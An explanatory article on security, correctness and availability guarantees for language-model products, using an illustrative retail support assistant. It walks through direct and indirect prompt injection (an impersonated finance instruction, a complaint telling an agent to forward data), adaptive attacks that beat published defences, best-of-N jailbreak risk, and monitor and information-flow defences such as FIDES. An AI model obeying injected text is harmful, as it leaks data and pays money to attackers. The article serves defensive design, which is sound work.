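# Security properties and reliability guarantees for the outputs of AI systems

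## How do security, correctness and availability differ?

An organisation that uses an AI system wants it to be secure, correct and available. Security means that the system does not leak data or follow instructions from unauthorised people, correctness means that its answers are right, and availability means that it is running when people need it. Engineers have studied these properties in ordinary software for decades, largely in separate communities. All three matter in a product built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in everyday talk the word "reliable" is used for all of them. This leads to bad planning, because improving one property may not improve the others. Encrypting a connection does not make answers more accurate, and a model that rarely gets a fact wrong may still leak a customer file to someone who knows how to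 ask.

The operator is the organisation that deploys the system for its own staff or customers. The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and sells access to it. Usually, the operator's software sends text over the internet to the provider's machines and receives text back. The operator therefore controls what goes into the model and what happens to the output, but not the model itself.

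### A support assistant and four failures

Take a retailer that runs a support assistant on a provider's language model. The assistant reads customers' messages and order records, answers questions, and can issue refunds without waiting for a member of staff. It handles 100,000 conversations a month. (The retailer and its figures are illustrative.)

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant fails in four ways over a few months. A customer asks where her parcel is, and the reply contains another customer's home address. The assistant tells a second customer that he can return worn shoes within 60 days for a full refund, a rule the retailer has never had. One Tuesday, the assistant stops responding from one o'clock until six. Finally, a person who has never bought anything sends a message that imitates an instruction from the retailer's finance department, and the assistant pays that person a refund.

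News reports describe real cases similar to the invented rule and the outage. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* recounts how the support bot of Cursor, a code editor company, made up a company policy. Co-founder Michael Truell explained on Reddit that no such policy existed and that customers could use the product on multiple machines. The head of one security company pointed out in Fortune that this was not the first such case. Air Canada's chatbot had earlier advised a grieving customer to book a regular ticket and claim part of the fare back within 90 days. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* describes how he took the airline to a tribunal over that advice and won. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reported on 3 September 2026 that three of the best-known assistants had failed on the same day.

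### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far, which here includes the customer's message and any order records the retailer's software has pasted in, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a large body of text well, then train it further to follow instructions.

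Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. After the words "you can return shoes within", the tokens for 14, 30 and 60 all make good English, and each has some probability whatever the retailer's policy is. Usually the right number has by far the highest. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of a model that recalls a fact with 99 percent probability and misses it 1 percent of the time, even when the fact is in the text the model has just received. The miss can also depend on wording, so that the model recalls the fact for 99 percent of the plausible ways to ask but not for the rest. If every one of the retailer's conversations depended on such a fact, a 1 percent miss rate would mean 1,000 answers a month that were wrong but as fluent as the right ones.

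In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model that year, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They attribute this partly to developers training and grading models much as schools grade exams, where a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

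A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term confabulation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also applies the term to output that departs from the material the model received or contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. The assistant's 60-day rule would fit either definition. NIST lists confabulation and information security separately among its twelve risks of generative AI, so an operator who follows that list has to address both.

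### What security protects

Specialists usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security law cover all three. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". At the retailer, a customer's address should reach only that customer and the staff who need it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, so that only authorized people and programs can change an order or enter a refund. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it.

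A security property turns one part of the triad (confidentiality, integrity or availability) into a definite statement about what must not happen, or must stay possible, even when an adversary chooses the inputs. For example, "No reply ever contains the address of anyone except the customer who has logged in" is a security property, and it must hold however cleverly a message is worded. It doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is true, and neither does any part of the triad.

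### Faults, errors and failures

Describing correctness and accidental breakdown requires a wider vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions intended for both engineers who had studied accidents and those who had studied attacks. Its basic distinction is between a fault, an error and a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

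The leaked address shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. Suppose a programmer at the retailer wrote an order lookup that matches customers by surname and postcode. This fault can lie dormant for months. Then a customer gets in touch who has the same surname and postcode as someone else, and the lookup fetches the wrong record. The text that goes to the model now contains a stranger's address, which is an error. If the customer only asks about the shop's opening hours, the address probably never appears in the reply and no failure follows. If she asks where her parcel is going, the reply gives her the stranger's address, which is a failure.

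Chains of faults and failures also extend across companies, because a component's failure becomes a fault in any system that depends on it. The provider's Tuesday afternoon outage is a failure with its own cause, such as a bad software update. That outage is also an external fault for the retailer, whose engineers can plan for it but cannot prevent or repair it.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults in several ways, and the most useful here is by intent. Malicious faults come from someone who means to do harm by halting the service, reading secrets or altering the system. Non-malicious faults include mistakes, like the lookup, and deliberate decisions that turn out badly. The retailer's decision to let the assistant pay refunds without human approval, because approval takes staff time, may be one of these.

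A single failure can involve both malicious and non-malicious faults. The stranger's message about the refund is an attack, meaning a malicious external fault. It succeeds only because of a weakness already inside the system, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. Here, the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text with no rigorous separation between them, which Russinovich and colleagues consider the root of the problem. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The vulnerability itself is non-malicious, because nobody at the provider or the retailer meant any harm by building the system that way.

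The same taxonomy lists properties that a dependable system may have to different degrees. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness for correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system. The remaining properties are maintainability and, for security, confidentiality. A wrong answer about opening hours is only a failure of reliability, but one about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could also be a failure of safety.

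A service can have the same availability in two months but be less reliable in one of them. Suppose the assistant goes down once for five hours in a 30-day month. Its availability is 99.3 percent, because it was down for 5 of 720 hours. Three hundred one-minute interruptions would also add up to five hours and give the same availability. A customer with a one-line question would hardly notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) that needs an unbroken hour to work through a batch of returns. A run that starts at a random moment has less than a 1 percent chance of meeting the single outage. If the short interruptions fall at random, the run has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one of them.

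The list includes correctness only within the phrase "correct service". Avižienis and colleagues separate failures of content, where the service delivers the wrong information, from failures of timing and from halts, where it delivers nothing. They also ask whether the system signals the failure and whether all users see the same thing. A hallucination and an outage are near opposites by these criteria. The outage is a halt that affects every customer alike and produces error messages. The retailer misses about 700 conversations if customers write at an even rate round the clock, and more on a busy afternoon, but the support team knows within minutes. The invented refund rule is a content failure without any signal. One customer gets it, the next customer gets the right rule, and the logs record both replies as successful.

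So whether a reply was a failure has to be decided case by case. The procedure for deciding is called the oracle. A person, a program or another model can carry it out, and it can also make mistakes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore separates what counts as a failure from how failures are observed. The distinction matters when an operator estimates an error rate for its own mix of tasks.

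### Integrity is not truth, and availability has two owners

Dependability and security overlap in two attributes, integrity and availability, and both words mislead.

In security, integrity concerns alteration rather than honesty, which the word suggests in ordinary English. The *integrity* entry in NIST's glossary of security terms collects about twenty definitions from government documents, and nearly all of them concern whether someone has changed or destroyed data without authorization. When the assistant invents its 60-day rule, the policy document on the retailer's server is still as the legal department left it, so its integrity is intact even though the assistant's answer is false. Conversely, an intruder who breaks into the order database and corrects a misspelt street name makes the record more accurate but violates its integrity.

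The glossary does contain an exception for satellite navigation, where integrity measures how far users can trust the information to be correct and includes timely warnings when they should not use it. That is close to what an operator would like from a language model, but it is a specialised usage. Some writers on AI widen the word in a similar way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the integrity of a language-model system to include "correctness of model behavior" and of outputs, alongside the logs and stored memories that a security engineer would expect. This covers the damage done by an attacker who corrupts the model's behaviour, which the older definition describes poorly, but it also makes every hallucination a security failure. The narrow meaning is safer in a contract, because a buyer might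 take a vendor's promise of "data integrity", which the vendor can keep with digital signatures and access controls, as a promise of true answers.

Availability causes a different kind of confusion because it is treated as part of both security and reliability. An older definition of security, quoted by Avižienis and colleagues, includes preventing the "unauthorized withholding of information", which implies that someone is withholding it. An outage is a security failure if a criminal floods the provider's servers with requests until they stop responding, and a reliability failure if an engineer at the provider installs a faulty update. The retailer's customers see the same blank window in both cases, and the cause may not be known for a long time. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers had identified no common cause after the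 outages of 3 September 2026, so nobody outside could tell whether the overlap was a coincidence or the services shared a hidden dependency.

If availability is taken literally as "readiness for correct service", an assistant that responds to everyone with nonsense is unavailable. In practice, operators and providers measure availability as the share of time, or of requests, for which the service responds as agreed. A fluent falsehood usually counts as a response, so an assistant can be measured as available for a whole month in which it gives a thousand wrong answers.

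### Sorting the four failures

An operator can classify an incident by asking who caused it, what damage it did, and whether an adversary could repeat it at will. The table below uses the causes assumed so far. If the cause is different, the same failure can fall under the guarantee in another row.

| Failure | Cause | Loss | Can an adversary repeat it at will? | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
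| Another customer's address in a reply | A programmer's mistake in the order lookup | Confidentiality | Yes, for anyone who works out what triggers it | Security |
| Invented refund rule | The model's own text generation; no attacker | Truth of the answer | Not on a single try, but persistence helps | Correctness |
| Five hours of downtime | A faulty update at the provider | Access to the service | No; an attacker with enough traffic could cause a similar outage | Availability |
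| Refund to a stranger | The stranger's message, acting on a vulnerability | Money, and the integrity of the refund records | Yes, until the retailer closes the route | Security |

The address leak is a security failure even though nobody attacked anything. Under the U.S. Code, an occurrence is an incident if it jeopardises confidentiality "without lawful authority" or violates security policies, and neither condition requires an attacker. Language models add new ways to leak information by accident. Russinovich and colleagues describe a support model that receives an internal price list so that it can offer one customer a discount, and that might then paste the whole list into its email. An accidental outage fits the statute's wording much less clearly, and several other borderline cases between security and reliability are also open to dispute.

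A low error rate does not protect an operator against someone who deliberately tries many times. Suppose the assistant states the invented refund rule in 1 percent of conversations about returns. An honest customer who asks once has a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Someone who wants the false promise in writing can open a hundred fresh conversations and, if each is an independent draw, has a 63 percent chance of getting it at least once. A statistical bound on errors among ordinary customers is useful evidence about those customers, but it does not limit what a patient adversary can obtain. The retailer needs a control that holds on every attempt to set that limit, such as a payment system that blocks any refund without a matching order, whatever text the model produces.

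## What kinds of guarantee are there?

A guarantee is a claim about future behaviour, together with the assumptions and evidence that support it. Two guarantees can sound alike but have very different support. The claim that the retailer's assistant "does not overpay refunds" could mean that engineers have proved it, that testers found few mistakes in a sample, or only that a supplier will pay compensation when the assistant does overpay.

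### From proof to compensation

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. Suppose the retailer places a small conventional program, a payment gate, between the assistant and the payment system. The gate keeps a running total of each customer's refunds for the day. When the assistant proposes a refund, the gate pays it only if the new total would be at most $100. The total starts at zero, and each proposal either leaves it unchanged or brings it to at most $100, so no sequence of proposals can push it above $100. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so the cap holds even if the model hallucinates or a stranger has hijacked it.

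But the proof is about the description, and the real system may differ from it. Suppose a customer's total stands at $60 and two requests for $40 arrive at the same moment. Two copies of the gate may both read $60 and both pay, which brings the total to $140. If the assistant can also issue gift cards through another program, those don't pass through the gate.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe four steps: find out what security the users need, state it formally, model the system, and prove that the model satisfies the statement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a prepaid electricity meter whose design failed at an earlier step. The designers protected the amount of credit on the tokens customers bought, but not the tariff code, so a token with a tariff of a fraction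 of a cent per kilowatt-hour would keep the meter running almost for ever. Even with a valid proof that nobody could alter the credit, the electricity company would have lost money.

A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee, such as "With 95 percent confidence, the assistant gives wrong answers to fewer than 1 in 100 of our customers' questions about returns." To support this, the retailer could draw 300 of these questions at random and check every answer. If the true error rate were 1 percent or more, the chance that all 300 answers would be correct would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If all 300 answers are correct, the test therefore supports the claim at 95 percent confidence.

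*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* lists the assumptions behind this kind of inference. The test questions must follow the operational profile, which is the distribution of tasks and conditions in actual use. The tests must be independent, the configuration must stay fixed, and the oracle must judge accurately. A model update can invalidate the bound, and so can a rise in gift returns in January, which changes what customers ask. If test results depend on one another, 2,000 of them may carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Even a valid bound would allow nearly 200 wrong answers in a month with 20,000 conversations about returns.

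A measured rate describes only past tests, such as the assistant answering 970 of 1,000 questions correctly in October. The rate requires an honest count and a sound oracle. It supports a claim about November only if someone can show that November's questions will resemble the tested ones. Published benchmark scores usually lack this evidence. Many benchmark designers choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, so the scores may underestimate or overestimate accuracy for a retailer whose customers mostly ask about parcels.

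A provider might promise by contract that its service will respond 99.9 percent of the time, and agree to credit part of the monthly fee if it does not. Such a promise does not itself prevent failures, but it gives the provider a financial reason to keep its servers running and moves some of the loss from the operator to the provider. It depends on the operator being able to prove the breach and the provider being able to pay. If an outage costs the operator more than the credit, the operator bears the rest of the loss.

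### Every input or the average input

The refund cap holds for every possible message, whereas the bound on wrong answers applies to an average over the messages ordinary customers send, weighted by frequency. An attacker may need only one rare input, which would barely affect that average.

Inputs that trigger a fault can be very rare. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recounts Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults were of a kind triggered, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Repairing one of these faults makes almost no difference to reliability. But the rarity of a fault offers no protection against someone who can work out which input triggers it and profit from doing so.

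Anderson and Needham describe ordinary engineering as programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will, and security engineering as programming Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". For example, one of Britain's largest banks stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could work offline, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, then withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Accidental damage to a card would hardly ever produce another customer's valid account number, so the flaw could have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary use.

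Repetition widens the gap between the two kinds of claim. Someone who wants a false refund promise in writing, for example, can open a hundred conversations to get one. If an attack succeeds on 1 percent of independent tries, the probability of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The error rate among ordinary customers stays at 1 percent however many conversations they have, so the retailer should expect about three wrong answers in 300. The chance of at least one wrong answer is also about 95 percent, but the damage from these errors grows roughly in proportion to their number. An attacker who needs only one copy of the customer database can stop after the first success.

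The formula assumes that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Suppose an attack works 2 percent of the time on half of all forbidden requests and never on the other half. The average is still 1 percent. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 300 times has only about a 50 percent chance of success, because the attack never works on half the requests. An attacker who picks a new request at random each time still has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats these as separate cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that near-duplicates, independently sampled variations and attacks that adapt to the defence produce different curves, and advises testers to set the number of attempts before they begin.

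Experiments confirm that a single try understates the risk, by an amount that varies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times, with no special attack wording. Manual inspection found at least one success for about 42 percent of the requests. Three automated scoring procedures gave 50, 80 and 100 percent, so the result also depended heavily on the scoring method. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested defences that rewrite the prompt or check the response. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could make ten attempts. On one of the two models, most of that rise remained when the attacker never saw the responses, so that part did not depend on learning from them.

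### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two types of claim about every execution of a program, which need different proofs. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The paper studies programs in which several processes run at once, so their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all. Such interleaving is also how two copies of the payment gate can read the same total. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Lamport proved it with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The proof of the refund cap also uses an invariant.

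This sense of "safety" is a technical one. It covers any forbidden event, not only catastrophic ones.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also outside the set. The cap on daily refunds is a safety property because once the assistant has refunded $101 in a day, nothing it does later can undo the breach. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in the set. "Every customer who writes eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property because however long a customer has waited, the reply may still come.

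Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the assistant pays each approved refund exactly once" combines the safety property "it never pays the same refund twice" with the liveness property "it eventually pays each one". An operator has to ensure both, because a gate that blocks every payment satisfies the safety property but leaves every customer without a refund.

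### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching one run of a system and stopping the run before a forbidden step. The monitor has no information about the future or other possible runs, so it has to decide from the steps so far. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. One of his example policies prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether a file has been read. After a read, it halts the system at any attempt to send.

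Some safety properties, however, cannot be enforced by any such monitor. "No customer waits more than 30 seconds" is a safety property, since a breach happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the assistant would only make the wait longer. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues added this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The retailer can observe an outage at its provider but cannot prevent it, which helps explain why promises about uptime take the form of statistics and contracts.

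Even when a monitor can enforce a policy, it must receive every relevant step and be able to stop the system, and the system must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule about file reads works only if its definition of sending includes them all.

"The answer is true" fails for a different reason, which is that a monitor can't test it from the answer alone. It has the form of a safety property, because a false answer is a definite event that nothing afterwards can erase. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include partial correctness, which means that a program never finishes with a result that violates its specification. To enforce the cap, the monitor compares a total and an amount, both of which it holds. But the sentence "you can return worn shoes within 60 days" is identical whether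 the retailer's limit is 60 days or 14, so the monitor needs the current returns policy to check it. To check "your parcel is on the van", it needs a reliable report from the depot.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out this boundary for AI agents that use tools, such as an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers exactly, given a trusted clock. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" is also a safety property, but someone or something must decide whether the text contains personal information, and that decision can be wrong. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a safety policy if and only if it can recognise violations from past actions and from yes-or-no facts that it can take as correct.

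If the judge can make mistakes, the guarantee is statistical. The operator must trade missed violations against false alarms, and Ray shows that no combination of rules using the same information can improve on the best available tradeoff. Conformal prediction, a method of calibrating on examples, can bound the average miss rate, but sometimes only by blocking everything. Ray also shows that a bound calibrated on ordinary examples does not carry over to messages an attacker has rewritten to get past the judge.

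### Why secrecy takes more than one run

Some security properties compare different runs of a system. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, which holds between two groups of users when nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. Formally, for any sequence of commands, the second group's outputs must be identical if the first group's commands are deleted and the system is run again from the same starting point. At the retailer, deleting everything one customer typed should leave every other customer's replies unchanged.

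Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why watching one run of a program cannot show whether it leaked a secret. Suppose a program holds a secret bit whose value is 1, and it prints 1. Whether it leaked the secret depends on what it would have printed if the bit had been 0, which even a complete record of the run does not contain. They call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

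Removing some of a system's possible runs can never break a safety property, but it can break some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit. It satisfies a policy requiring the possible outputs to be the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the options of printing 0 and 1, every remaining run was allowed before, but the system now always prints the secret and violates the policy. Filters can cause the same problem because they work by removing some replies. If the retailer's assistant refuses to discuss an order only when the fraud team is investigating it, the customer can infer the investigation from the refusal.

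A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. The ban on sending after a file read stops the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Some systems apply more selective versions of this idea to AI agents by labelling data and tracking where it goes.

An average is also a property of a set of runs rather than a single run. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time over all executions, a common measure in service level agreements (SLAs), the contract clauses that promise a level of service. A slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. An error rate is likewise measured over many conversations. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness as another example. Testing whether rewording a question changes the assistant's answer requires asking both versions and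 comparing the answers.

### Is every guarantee only probabilistic?

One could object that the distinction between proofs and rates is artificial. The gate may contain a bug or an administrator may misconfigure it, so the chance of an excessive refund is never zero. Evidence from real attacks supports this. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from design and management blunders, and attackers rarely broke the encryption.

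But the two kinds of uncertainty have different consequences when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose the retailer's engineers are 99 percent sure that the gate works as described and covers every route to a payment. If they are right, no attack can exceed the cap. Their doubt is about a single fact, so the chance that any attack succeeds is at most 1 percent, whether there are 300 attacks or 3,000. If a filter instead has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each attack, the probability that at least one of 300 gets through is 95 percent.

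The objection still has some force, because the engineers' 99 percent is a judgement not based on trials. If they are wrong, an attacker who finds the gap may be able to exploit it every time. The retailer can at least look for the gap by listing every program that can move money and checking that each one goes through the gate, but it has no comparable list of all the wordings that might fool a filter.

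The objection raises a practical problem for the many real systems that combine exact rules with fallible detectors. Suppose an attack must get past two detectors, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the same trick fools both, the figure can be as high as 10 percent, and without evidence of independence the operator can't guarantee a lower one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that bounds the probability of a policy violation without assuming that detectors fail independently.

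It is less clear how much protection a purely probabilistic monitor gives. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such monitor, ProbGuard, reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 percent in tests with household agents, which still completed about 80 percent of their tasks. The bounds on ProbGuard's accuracy depend on how many past runs it has observed. The survey found no study that compared this trade-off between safety and task completion with hard enforcement on the same tasks. It suggests using probabilistic monitors for early warning and hard blocks for severe violations that a system can identify with certainty. A refund above the cap qualifies for a hard block, but an invented returns policy qualifies only if the gate has the real policy to compare it with.

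## Which security properties can be guaranteed?

An operator can guarantee a security property when ordinary software outside the model enforces it on every attempt, as the payment gate does with the daily refund cap. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why enforcement belongs outside the model. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work for a security property to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small and predictable. A language model that decides which requests to refuse becomes part of that base, even though its output is partly random and an attacker can keep trying.

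### Limits that hold for any output

To see what a control guarantees, assume that the model's output could be anything, including exactly what an attacker would choose. The table applies this test to four controls on the retailer's support assistant. (The figures are again illustrative.)

| Control | Rule at the retailer | Worst result of any output | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The order lookup takes the account number from the login and ignores any number the model supplies | The customer sees all of their own records | A thief with a stolen password sees them too |
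| Isolation between customers | Each customer has a separate memory and a separate search index | The damage stays within one customer's data | Text that goes into every prompt, such as an internal price list, can reach anyone |
| Spending limit | The gate pays only against a paid order, up to $100 per customer and $5,000 in total each day | $5,000 in undeserved refunds in a day | The loss recurs daily until someone notices |
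| Sandboxed tool | The postage calculator runs without network access or customer files | A wrong postage price | The retailer may have to honour the price |

Under these rules, the stranger who imitated the finance department gets nothing, because he has no paid order. The system also can't send the reply with another customer's address, provided the lookup uses the account number instead of surname and postcode.

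*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes access control for agents as a graph. Users, tools, files and databases are points, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access the second. For example, customer A has an arrow to A's own orders but not to customer B's. The agent is also a point, and it needs arrows to every customer's orders to serve them all, so the software has to restrict each request to what the current customer may see.

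A warning in the prompt cannot replace that narrowing. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes annotation (instructing the model to respect a boundary) from enforcement (changing what the model receives or what its output can do). If the software removes B's record before the model runs, and the input contains no other copy, B's address can appear in the reply only if the model invents it by chance. If the software instead leaves the record in and adds an instruction not to disclose it, secrecy depends on how often the model complies.

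Isolation also has to last between sessions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads one user's private budget, keeps it in long-term memory and later includes it in a reply to someone else. The paper also notes that sandboxes restrict what a tool can reach but can't stop it from misusing what it can reach.

### How prompt injection works

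These caps give little protection when an agent needs broad permissions to do its job. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer has an internal assistant that can read every complaint and send email. She asks it to summarise the day's complaints about the courier and email the summary to Dana in logistics. One complaint includes text made to look like an instruction to forward the complaints to an outside address. The supervisor is allowed to read complaints and to email outsiders, so access control would let the assistant read the complaints and forward them.

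*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such agents run. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model then either gives a final reply or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software makes it, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. Because the model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, its next tool call depends on the hostile complaint as well as on the supervisor's request.

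Separators between the parts don't solve this. A language model computes each new token from a weighted mixture of the earlier text. As Alpay and Alpay explain, separators add text to that mixture, but nothing in the computation forces the untrusted part's influence to zero.

Siu and colleagues call the hostile complaint an indirect prompt injection, because it comes from a source with no authority over the task. The stranger's refund message was a direct injection, in which the user's own message conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the retailer's.

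Useful agents depend on instructions in outside text, such as a tool's documentation, so an operator can't simply forbid them. Siu and colleagues add that the same request to delete a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who made it and why. A detector that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two.

### Why training and filters give no bound

Some developers have tried to make models resist injection by training them to rank the user's instructions above text in documents. Others mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting, or run a classifier that looks for injected instructions. These defences can greatly lower the attack rate. In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent but only 20 against one with Tool Filter, which has the model discard the tools it won't need at the start.

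That figure describes one fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites an evaluation by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. Attack success rates near zero had previously been reported for most of the twelve.

Dongol also proves that marking can't give a guarantee by itself. For any way of marking text, and any model that follows a certain injected instruction when the text is unmarked, one can define another model that ignores the marks and treats the marked text exactly as the first model treats the unmarked text. To rule out this second model, the operator has to assume that the real model respects the marks, which is what is in doubt.

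Such defences are still worth having as an extra layer because they reduce the number of attacks that the harder controls have to handle.

### How information-flow control protects an agent

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would send data somewhere it isn't allowed to go. It assumes that injected text may well fool a model that reads it, so it prevents that model from choosing the agent's actions. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, would handle the supervisor's request as follows.

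1. A planner model receives the supervisor's request, which the software labels as trusted. It asks for the day's complaints about the courier.
2. The software fetches the complaints and labels them untrusted, with a list of the people who may read them. It stores the text under a name, say complaints_1, and shows the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of complaints_1. A second, quarantined model reads the complaints and writes one. The injected passage may influence this model, but the model has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
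4. The software stores the result as summary_1. Because it derives from the complaints, it inherits their labels.
5. The planner requests an email to Dana with summary_1 as the body. The software checks the labels against a policy, then inserts the text and sends the email.

The planner selected the tool and the recipient without access to the complaints, so the injected passage could not change either.

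If z is derived from x and y, it inherits the join of their labels, ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. For secrecy, a label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers in both sets. If Ann, Dana and Lee may read one document and Dana, Lee and Raj may read another, then only Dana and Lee may read a summary of both.

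Two policies cover most cases. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. An operator can require both for tools that send data out. The second alone wouldn't stop an injected passage from triggering an email, but it would limit the recipients to people already allowed to see the contents.

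Some tasks are harder because the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. Suppose the supervisor wants the assistant to open a claim for each complaint that reports a damaged parcel. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. A dishonest complainant can still obtain a false "yes", and so a false claim, but can't send the planner a new instruction through a one-bit answer. The planner may also open the full text, but its whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

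CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same separation in a different form. Its planner writes a program from the user's request before seeing any outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks labels on its values and checks those labels before each tool call.

### The price in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With the label checks on, no attack that violated the policy succeeded. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator has to label data without a list of the attacks.

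The next table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack messaging | 93 | 20 | 48 |

Hiding text from the planner restored much of the task completion lost to the checks alone, except in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden variables. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

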